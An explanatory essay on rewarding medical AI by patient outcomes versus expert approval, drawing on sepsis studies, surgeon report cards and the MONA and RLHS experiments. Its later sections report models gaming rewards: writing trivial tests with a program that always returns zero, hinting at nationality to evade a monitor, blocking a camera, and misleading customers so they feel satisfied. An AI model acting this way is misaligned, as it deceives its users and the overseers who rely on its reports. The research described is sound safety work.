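The successes with X-rays, emergency patients, news and hospital notes all involve predicting events. To recommend an action, a model also needs to know how much the action would change the event. In the notation used for the knee operation, a forecaster estimates the average outcome among people with certain characteristics x, given the care they usually receive:

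E[Y | x].

Someone choosing a treatment needs the treatment effect for those people:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x].

The two can rank patients in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| Patient | Risk of death without treatment | Risk with treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 39% | 1 point |
| Ben | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

A perfect forecaster would put Anna's risk at four times Ben's, but Ben would benefit five times as much from the treatment. If a hospital can treat only one of them and chooses by risk, it will wrongly choose Anna.

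Forecasts are more useful when researchers already know the effect of the treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer relied on randomised trials showing that prompt treatment of a blocked artery reduces deaths and complications by about a quarter. If that holds for everyone with a blockage, the patients most likely to have one gain most from being tested, apart from those too frail for treatment. The knee-pain team had no comparable estimate of how much a knee replacement helps patients with different X-rays.

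A developer could use a proper scoring rule to train a chatbot to tell the woman with the worn meniscus how likely her knee is to improve within a year. The chatbot could give one probability for patients who have the operation and another for those who don't. Because of confounding, the two probabilities could differ and both be perfectly calibrated even if the operation does nothing, so the chatbot would still need the sham-surgery trial to advise her.

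## What goes wrong when outcomes are the reward?

A forecast can be accurate without changing anyone's treatment. But if a developer rewards a chatbot's advice whenever the patient does well, any mistake about why patients did well will affect the advice. Rewarding outcomes has gone wrong with hospital records, simulated patients, and surgeons whose death rates were public.

### Sicker patients get more treatment

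Confounding can make a treatment that saves lives look deadly. Suppose doctors see 1,000 severe cases of a disease and 1,000 mild ones, and treat most of the severe cases but few of the mild ones:

| Cases | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

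The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. Yet overall, 33% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated ones, because most of the treated patients were already severely ill. If a model earned 1 point for each survivor in these records, recommending treatment would earn 0.67 on average and advising against it would earn 0.82. Training would therefore teach the model to advise against the treatment.

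A developer who knows how ill each patient was can correct the error by comparing the two options for the same mix of patients. With equal numbers of severe and mild cases, 22.5% would die if everyone had the treatment and 30% if nobody did. But the records leave out some of what doctors respond to, such as how a patient looks.

Even when the records show how ill patients were, a training method can mistake the effect of illness for an effect of treatment. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to train a system to choose among clot-preventing drugs. The reward depended mainly on how disabled patients were three months later. A standard method for estimating a new policy's performance from old records suggested the system did better than physicians (p = 0.0002). A common check for hidden confounding suggested that only a very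 strong hidden factor could explain the gain.

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from their condition before treatment. The predictions accounted for 70% of the variation, so the reward had mostly reflected how ill patients already were. When Rhee rewarded only the difference between actual and predicted results, the estimated gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.291). In principle, a real advantage should have survived this adjustment, because subtracting a prediction made before treatment changes every policy's score by the same amount. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, but Rhee estimates the loss at no more than about 27%, which would have left a gain of 0.0074.

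A chatbot's developer could avoid confounding by randomly choosing between two answers that doctors consider acceptable, as in a clinical trial. The rewards would then be fair on average, but each one would still depend heavily on luck.

### Luck, delay and other causes

To find out which of two answers leads to fewer treatment failures, a developer needs about this many patients in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

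Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With the 2.2% and 2.0% failure rates seen in the Penda trial, n is about 80,000 patients in each group, far more than the trial had. If the rates were 20% and 10%, n would be about 200.

Training can combine weak evidence from many questions, so it doesn't need a significant result for each one. But the evidence here is extremely weak. If half the patients get the answer with the 2.2% failure rate and half get the other answer, the choice of answer explains about 0.005% of the variation in the reward.

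Outcomes also fit poorly with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. A reward model can score eight answers to the woman with the painful knee, but she can follow only one of them. The developer would have to compare her result with those of other patients, who differ from her in many ways.

When a system for intensive care is rewarded only on whether patients survive, it can fall into what *medR* (2026) calls "superstitious learning". A robust patient may survive poor care, and a very ill one may die despite excellent care, so the system learns from coincidences. In tests on sepsis and ventilation, a system trained this way matched the care given to survivors less closely than systems with more frequent rewards did. That measure is imperfect, since some survivors recovered in spite of their care.

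Many outcomes also arrive too late to be useful. It takes a year to find out whether the woman's knee has improved, and it may take ten to find out whether a pill has prevented heart attacks. By then the developer will probably have replaced the chatbot. Rewarding earlier results instead would favour treatments that work quickly. A steroid injection can ease a painful knee for a few weeks without helping a year later, so a reward measured after one month could favour it over exercises that help more in the long run.

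The woman may ignore the advice, and her pain will also depend on her surgeon, her job and how often she exercises. If only one patient in five follows the advice, the difference between the two groups shrinks to a fifth, and the developer needs 25 times as many patients to detect it, which would be two million in each group in the Penda example. A long consultation adds another difficulty, because a single result has to serve as the reward for every reply.

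### Sepsis treatment learned from survival

Intensive-care records seem well suited to outcome rewards, because patients receive many treatments within days and hospitals record who dies. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system called the AI Clinician on such records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain.

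The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 admissions to intensive care in Boston. Komorowski and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and grouped the doses into 25 combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers estimated from the records how likely each combination was to move a patient from one state to another, and calculated which combination had the highest expected reward in each state.

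In records from 128 other hospitals, the AI Clinician's choices had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' choices. Death rates were also lowest among patients whose doses had been close to its recommendations. But no doctor had treated these patients on its advice. Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value by giving more weight to patients whose doctors had happened to do what it would have recommended:

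weight = product, over all decisions, of (probability that the system picks the dose given) / (probability that doctors pick it)

If a system picks a single dose at each decision, one mismatch with the dose a patient actually received reduces that patient's weight to zero. With 13 decisions and a 60% chance of a match each time, only about one patient in 770 would count.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, found this problem in a similar system trained on the same database (*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, 2018). On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and they had unusually short stays. The system also tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so options that doctors had rarely tried looked better.

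By one estimate, the best policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors, but that estimate was based only on patients who had received neither, and they were less ill. Gottesman and colleagues also found that patients did better when their doses were close to the recommended ones. But the same was true when the recommendations were random or the policy was to give nothing, because patients on low doses were generally less ill. So the low death rate among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's is weak evidence that its advice was good.

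In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues tried to reproduce the system with 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In the case they present, their version recommended no treatment for several hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. They partly blamed the reward, which counted survival but ignored blood pressure. Their version was not an exact copy, because it used one-hour time blocks and sicker patients.

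*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) replied that the evaluation did not favour the least ill patients. But it accepted that "little inference can be drawn" about who was right where the system and the doctors differ. Following the system would change a patient's treatment only in those cases. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) added that doctors who know more than the records show may get better results than the system, even if the system has a higher estimated value.

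Later systems have used data from more hospitals and more frequent rewards. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Its reward combined deaths with hourly measures such as blood pressure. In records of 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals, the system recommended vasopressin for 87%, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the system's advice (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

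Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences could have affected this result. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin did not show a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test the system's rule for when to start the drug, so the rule could still be right. Testing that would require a new trial comparing the rule with usual care.

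Work published in 2026 still relies heavily on old records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such records to choose steroid doses in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) extends this line of work to language models. According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), clinical use "remains far from reality", mainly because researchers lack good ways to evaluate the systems.

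### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Doctors' decisions also determine which outcomes anyone sees. For example, 50 out of 1,000 people with chest pain might have a blocked artery. If doctors test 200 of the 1,000 and find 30 of the blockages, the other 20 are among the 800 people they did not test. A model trained only on the tested patients will learn that 15% of people with chest pain have a blockage, when the true rate is 5%. If the developer counts everyone else as healthy, the model will learn that none of the untested patients has a blockage, when 2.5% of them do.

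This problem is called selective labels, and a reward can make it worse. If a chatbot advises against a test and nobody finds a blockage, the advice appears to have been right. Rewarding that advice leads the chatbot to repeat it to similar people, so fewer of them have tests and the records contain even fewer blockages that could correct it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) addresses the related problem of evaluating a policy when the chance that a reward is missing depends on what the reward would have been.

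Child protection agencies face the same difficulty. An agency that does not investigate a report may never learn that a child was being harmed, and one that takes a child into care will not learn whether the child would have been safe at home. Removals would be a poor substitute for the missing outcomes because, like the transfusions in hospital notes, they are professionals' decisions.

A decision sometimes causes the outcome that seems to justify it. When doctors expect a patient to die and stop treatment, the patient's death appears to confirm their judgment. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that such self-fulfilling prophecies affect the records used for training. But they also point out that the doctors may have recognised who was dying. The records don't show whether the patient died because treatment stopped or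 would have died anyway.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Even complete records can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a program widely used by American health systems to find patients who needed extra help. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for enrolment, and doctors could recommend others with above-average scores.

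Sick people usually need more care, but spending on their care also depends on their access to it. Black patients had less access, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. When patients were scored by predicted cost, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the costs reflected unequal access. A chatbot rewarded for lowering its users' medical bills could likewise score well by discouraging them from seeing a doctor.

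Surrogate endpoints are tempting because they arrive quickly and vary less than deaths do. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for them. A surrogate has to predict the final outcome, and once we know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment a patient had should not improve the prediction:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the final outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. In other words, the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to go through the surrogate.

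Suppose 10% of people with normal blood pressure die within some period, compared with 20% of those with high blood pressure. A drug raises the share with normal pressure from 40% to 80%. If the drug has no other effect on survival, deaths fall from 16% to 12%. But if it also causes fatal bleeding in another 6% of patients, deaths rise to 18%. Blood pressure improves equally in both cases, so a reward for lower blood pressure would favour the drug either way. The heart drugs in the CAST trial failed Prentice's test in this way, since they suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths.

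To check a surrogate, researchers need trials that measured both it and the final outcome, but the developer chose a surrogate to avoid waiting for final outcomes. A surrogate that works for one drug may also fail for another with different side effects. Jeter and colleagues call for including blood pressure in the reward for sepsis treatment, which would reduce the noise but add the risk that the surrogate fails. Doctors have traditionally aimed for an average blood pressure above 65 mmHg in these patients, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes growing evidence that a single target doesn't suit everyone.

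Final outcomes can be poor measures too. The stroke patients in Rhee's study took drugs mainly to prevent another stroke, but their disability after three months depended largely on how severe the first one had been. A reward for less disability could therefore miss most of the drugs' intended benefit. Rhee found no significant reduction in new strokes either.

### Choosing which outcomes count

Someone has to choose an outcome before anyone can measure an effect on it. The AI Clinician's reward counted every death as equally bad and every survival as equally good, regardless of how the patient felt about being kept alive. In 2026, Komorowski and his co-authors objected to training data in which death counts as failure. They argue that sepsis is the natural end of life for some frail patients, and that doctors should also consider comfort, dignity and what the patient wants.

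Take a patient who can choose between six months of life with 60 days in hospital and four months with 10 days in hospital. One way to score the options is

score = days alive − w × days in hospital,

where w is how many days of life the patient would give up to avoid a day in hospital. With w at 0.5, the first option scores 150 and the second 115. With w at 2, the scores are 60 and 100. Perfect data on survival would not tell the developer which value of w to use.

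A developer who assigns an outcome the same value for everyone is deciding for patients how much it matters to them. Even doctors who know a disease well can't know how much a particular patient dislikes hospitals. Researchers also make this decision for patients when they combine outcomes into one measure. In the Penda trial, for example, a death and a return visit for unresolved symptoms each counted as one treatment failure.

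The chatbot could instead ask patients what they want and be rewarded according to how fully they achieve it. This seems fairer, although many people don't know how they would feel about an illness until they have it. The chatbot might also learn to steer patients towards goals that are easy to achieve. If it persuades the woman with the painful knee that she doesn't want to run again, it could earn the full reward for a modest recovery.

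### Shortcuts in simulated patients

A simulator avoids many of these problems, since it can give every patient a known condition and score each decision immediately. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, used simulators to train a small medical model from Google, MedGemma. The model could ask about a patient's symptoms and test results, one at a time, before choosing an action. Its reward was

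reward = value of the action for that patient − 0.03 × number of questions.

The researchers set the values by hand instead of using real patients' outcomes. They trained the model with GRPO on three tasks. The table shows its scores before and after training on this reward alone. In the refill task, the model had first learned from examples of careful questioning.

| Task | High-risk test cases | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
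|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent diagnosis | 2 of 60 | 0.251 → 0.285 | 0.160 → 0.098 | 2.5 → 1.8 |
| Prescription refills | 7 of 60 | 0.318 → 0.431 | 0.195 → 0.032 | 2.8 → 1.3 |
| Blood-thinner doses | 6 of 60 | −0.022 → −0.012 | 0.396 → 0.627 | 2.8 → 1.4 |

In all three tasks, the average score rose while the model asked fewer questions. In the first two, the model did worse on the dangerous cases. One simulated patient had abdominal pain and needed emergency treatment. The best strategy was to ask four questions and then start treatment, which scored 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which scored 0.17.

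The scoring may explain why the model learned this shortcut. Asking one fewer question in each of 60 cases saves 1.8 points. Before the penalty for questions, emergency treatment was worth 0.75 points more than admission for that patient, so making the same mistake in two such cases would lose 1.5 points. The model could therefore gain overall by asking less, provided that it did no worse on the other 58. Even so, the best possible strategy for the diagnosis task scored higher than the trained model while asking almost four questions per case.

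The fall in questions is better established than the harm in emergencies, because the figures for dangerous cases are very uncertain. The diagnosis test included only two such cases, though Murphy and Saenz repeated the training three times and report the average. They ran the other two tasks once each. The refill task shows the same pattern with seven dangerous cases, but in the dosing task the score on high-risk cases rose. Murphy and Saenz attribute this rise to the model choosing strong treatment without checking enough, which happens to suit patients at high risk of clots.

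In the diagnosis task, adding a training reward for informative questions raised the average score further, to 0.313, and kept the high-risk score at 0.157, about where it had started. The model still asked only 2.1 questions per case.

### Surgeons and hospitals judged by results

People also find shortcuts when others judge them by outcomes. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 added individual surgeons' rates. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that the adjustment leaves out.

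If a surgeon operates on 80 low-risk patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die, the overall death rate is 3.6%. Turning away the high-risk patients lowers the rate to 2% without any improvement in skill. If 20% of the patients turned away die without surgery, deaths among the original 100 rise from 3.6 to 5.6. Adjusting for risk prevents the surgeon from improving the rate by turning patients away only if the adjustment includes the risk factors the surgeon can see.

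In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this effect by comparing changes in the two states with changes elsewhere, using the records of older Americans from 1987 to 1994. They followed everyone who had been in hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on would not distort the results. Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with large improvements, but most had looked only at patients who had the operation.

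After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill, measured by their hospital use in the previous year, but heart attack patients in general were not. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly fewer later admissions for heart failure. Among sicker patients, later admissions for heart failure rose by just over two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one analysis, but not clearly in another.

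In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had begun accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards. But the report cards also led more of the sickest patients to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the harm outweighed the benefits, at least in the short run. Similarly, a chatbot judged by its users' health could answer easy questions and send difficult patients elsewhere.

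Researchers disagree more about a later American scheme. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The scheme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can reduce readmissions by preparing patients better for going home, but also by being reluctant to readmit them. A patient who dies at home within the 30 days also counts as not readmitted.

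Readmissions fell, but in 2018 Rishi Wadhera and colleagues reported that more patients with heart failure or pneumonia were dying within 30 days of discharge. The increase was mainly among patients whom hospitals had not readmitted. Rohan Khera and colleagues found in the same year that these deaths had been rising before the scheme and did not rise faster when it began. Dranove and colleagues could compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states, but the readmission penalties affected most of the country at once, so researchers have to compare death rates with those predicted from earlier trends. Different assumptions about those trends give different answers.

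## Should a model be rewarded for success that its overseers did not foresee?

An AI system rewarded only for results might find shortcuts that are harder to spot than a surgeon turning away the sickest patients to keep a death rate low. For example, a chatbot might learn to ask about pain in a way that makes patients report less of it. Its scores would rise just as they would if it had found a better treatment.

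Some researchers want overseers to judge an action before anyone knows its result. With this approval reward, a system gains nothing from a result that its overseers did not expect. That removes the incentive for some kinds of cheating, but the system also earns no credit for being right when its overseers are wrong.

### The case for judging the process

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought set out an early version of the argument. They contrast supervising outcomes, where training reinforces whatever worked, with supervising process, where people check that each step makes sense. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. In the same way, people could judge advice on iron supplements by whether the system giving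 it looked for randomised trials, checked that the participants resembled the person asking, and discarded badly biased studies.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring systems built from steps that people understand to systems trained directly on results. Results are often unavailable for long-term questions, such as what a vaccine does over decades. Every measure of results is also a proxy, so a capable enough system will eventually raise it by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the job. They concede that training directly on a measure almost always raises it further, and that this approach has performed better in computer vision and language.

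OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that process supervision produced a much more reliable reward model in mathematics, but adds that nobody knows how far the result extends to other fields. A mathematician can check whether one line of a proof follows from the line before, but a surgeon can't check the step "recommend the operation" without already knowing whether the operation works.

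### Approval in place of long-range planning

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose each action so as to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns nothing by itself can become more likely because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

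r₁ + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, but the training does not.

Ordinary training could teach a chatbot to persuade the woman with the painful knee to give up her goal of running again, because an easier goal makes a later reward more likely. With MONA, the later reward doesn't affect how the chatbot learns to handle the earlier conversation. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as they don't rate it above an honest conversation.

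MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. A chatbot can still learn to flatter its overseer, or to pad one answer with whatever a rubric rewards. Farquhar and colleagues think such cheating is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same ratings for both. In a programming task, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned a small reward for correct tests and a larger one if the program passed them. One of MONA's developers told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that the model given ordinary training would write a test that checked only an empty list, for which the right answer was zero, and then a program that always returned zero. The model trained with MONA earned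 lower rewards, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

In one task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably if the applicant was Welsh rather than English. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

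In the remaining task, a simulated agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block a camera with a box and then score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirms from the original data that one version of the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

The researchers designed all three tasks so that cheating would earn reward, so we can't infer from the results how often it would happen elsewhere. The programming result also depended on the rater. A rater that scored only correctness should have rated trivial tests as highly as thorough ones. Lindner told Filan that the language model rating the tests probably rewarded thoroughness as well as correctness, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

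Cheating returned when the researchers let approval depend on results. In one version of the loan task, they based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model in training again learned to hint at nationality, because the copy responded to the hints. A developer who waited to see how patients fared before approving a chatbot's advice could lose MONA's protection in the same way.

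Overseers can't rate every step, so a practical system would probably need a model of their approval. Heath tested such a model on the grid. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when approval was perfect. The run lasted about 1,500 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so more training might have helped.

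### What approval cannot teach

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move, now known as move 37, that experts first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned this move, because no overseer would have approved it. Partly for this reason, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. In Go, though, a surprising move that wins is certainly good because the rules define winning exactly, whereas a surprising treatment that lowers reported pain might have changed only what patients report, not how much pain they feel.

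MONA can still produce a system that is better than its overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system that always takes the most approved action does at least as well as an expert, if the approval for each action equals the true average result of taking it and then letting the expert take over. But this assumes that approval is accurate, and overseers can share a mistake. The surgeons in the earlier example expected the knee operation to remove 15 points of pain when it removed none. If they correctly believe that exercises remove 5 points, they will still prefer the operation, and training will teach the chatbot to recommend it. The reward will stay the same until the surgeons change their minds, however many patients fail to benefit.

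Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that this kind of training gives up much more than rare moves of genius. He accepts that it removes the incentive it targets, but says the system then learns to propose whatever looks best to someone who has not done the work. He imagines an AI that, while designing an aeroplane, proposes asking a supplier how hot its factory gets when tempering the steel for bolts. This might be an excellent question or a waste of time, and the overseer can't tell which without redoing much of the design. An emergency doctor would have similar trouble judging a heart test that a model recommended on the basis of 224 mostly weak signs.

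Farquhar and colleagues would let overseers consult prediction markets or commission research projects before giving approval. In an online discussion of *MONA*, one of its developers recommended showing overseers the immediate consequence of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, to avoid obvious errors. Even with this help, overseers would not learn that a chatbot's advice had left patients worse off a year later.

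### Approving a test without predicting its result

Overseers can approve of testing something without foreseeing the result. Suppose surgeons think there is a 90% chance that the knee operation removes 15 points of pain and a 10% chance that it removes none. They count its risks and inconvenience as 5 points. A sham-controlled trial would deprive 70 patients of an expected benefit of 8.5 points each (0.9 × 15 − 5), or 595 points in total. But the trial also has a 10% chance of sparing 10,000 later patients a useless operation, an expected benefit of 5,000 points (0.1 × 5 × 10,000). The surgeons should therefore approve the trial, even though they expect it to show that the operation works.

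If they were 99.9% sure, the expected gain would be only 50 points, against a loss of about 700, so they would refuse. On these figures, the trial stops being worthwhile once they are more than about 98.6% sure. Approval therefore lets overseers correct a mistaken belief only if they doubt it enough to allow a trial.

Overseers also don't need to understand why an idea might work to approve a trial of it. Nobody knows exactly what the knee-pain network detected in X-rays, but doctors could still approve one to see whether patients with high scores benefit more from a knee replacement. They would judge whether the trial was safe and well designed, and they could use its result in later judgments. This is compatible with MONA as long as the developer doesn't go back and reward the original proposal for turning out well.

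Doctors can't run a trial for each of the thousand ideas a system might have, so someone still has to decide which ideas deserve one. Byrnes thinks systems trained on approval will be especially bad at proposing ways to gather information, because people often can't explain to an outsider why they need to know something.

A small, reversible departure from usual practice is easier to approve than a trial, since little can go wrong. For example, the chatbot could suggest another month of exercises before the woman decides about surgery. But if overseers rate this suggestion the same as the usual advice, training will not favour it, even if the extra month helps most patients avoid surgery. The chatbot will learn to recommend it more often only after someone measures the results and the overseers raise their rating.

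### Advice that looks good until someone follows it

Overseers who judge an action in advance have to imagine its result, and the system can influence what they imagine. Filan raised this objection with Lindner and credited it to the researcher Richard Ngo. An AI system writing a book might win approval for its opening paragraph because the overseer imagines a bestseller and doesn't realize that the book will be propaganda.

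Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that something like this happens even with small models and simple tasks. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation with a chatbot:

- The **foresight value** is how useful the user expects the advice to be, given what they believe after the conversation.
- The **hindsight value** is how useful the advice should turn out to be, according to a model of the world that has not seen the conversation.

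If a chatbot falsely says that a television has the resolution a customer needs, the foresight value rises, but the hindsight value falls because the customer buys the wrong television.

In their main task, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose among three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1 for true usefulness, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

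A larger language model played the customers and chose the more satisfying of two conversations. It chose either immediately or after learning whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The researchers trained small Llama chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. The table shows results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training reward | Satisfaction | True usefulness |
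|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after results simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The customers were almost perfectly satisfied with a chatbot that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. When the researchers repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction but made the advice less useful, while training on hindsight ratings made it more useful.

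Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the result, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings would not have told a developer which was better.

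These raters were ordinary users or simulated ones, and they depended on the chatbot for the facts. A doctor who rates medical advice can often tell when a claim is false, so the study gives more reason to worry about rewarding patients' ratings than doctors'. But a doctor who has no time to check a statistic depends on the chatbot much as the customer does.

The results were also simulated and simple. A television either has the required resolution or it doesn't, whereas a patient may recover for many reasons. If the world model had learned from textbooks that recommend the knee operation, it would probably simulate a good recovery after surgery, and the raters would approve. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the world model create no incentive for the chatbot to deceive anyone, since its answers can't change them. But those errors could still lead training to favour the wrong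 treatment.

In one of their failed cases, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three products had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. Similarly, a patient who recovers after an operation doesn't see how she would have done without it.

Farquhar and colleagues still prefer foresight for very capable systems, because ratings based on results could bring back long-range cheating. They would use other methods to stop a system from misleading its overseers within one answer. For a chatbot that only gives advice, misleading the rater seems the more immediate danger, since it appeared even in a simple task. Rating in hindsight becomes riskier when a system can affect the evidence of its own success, for instance by writing the notes that raters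 later read.

### Good decisions with bad luck

Raters who know the result may also judge the luck instead of the decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose bypass surgery for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had made the same choice with the same information.

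Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said that results should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people for *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found that results influenced the ratings.

This bias could make a chatbot too cautious. If survivors of the bypass operation live to 70 on average, surgery gives the man an expected 13.8 more years (0.92 × 15), compared with 10 without it. But a death during surgery is obvious, while a man who declines surgery and dies at 65 doesn't look like a victim of bad advice. Raters could therefore teach the chatbot to advise against treatments with visible risks, even when those treatments do more good than harm.

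Baron and Hershey think that results are sometimes relevant. A bad result can suggest that the doctor knew something the rater doesn't, and a series of results can show that the doctor's estimate of the risk was wrong. If the true risk of death is 8%, we should expect about 80 deaths in 1,000 operations, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 9. One death is almost no evidence about the risk, but 120 would be strong evidence that it is higher than 8%.

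A developer could therefore hide the result of the case a doctor is rating and instead show the average results of many similar cases, grouped by what the chatbot knew when it gave its advice. The developer would then compare patients who received different advice. This comparison would still need random assignment or careful adjustment, because averaging removes luck but not confounding. Using cases from trials, or from earlier versions of the chatbot, would stop the model in training from influencing the figures used to reward it.

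The chatbot could then earn credit for a success that nobody foresaw, once it had happened too often to be luck. The doctors could also investigate the cause before approving more of that advice. If reported pain had fallen, they could check whether patients were walking further and taking fewer painkillers, or whether the chatbot had only changed how it asked about pain.

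## How can expert judgments and outcomes be combined?

When doctors' opinions and patients' results disagree, a developer can still use both. The simplest way is to average them, giving more weight to whichever is usually closer to the truth. Statisticians call this precision weighting.

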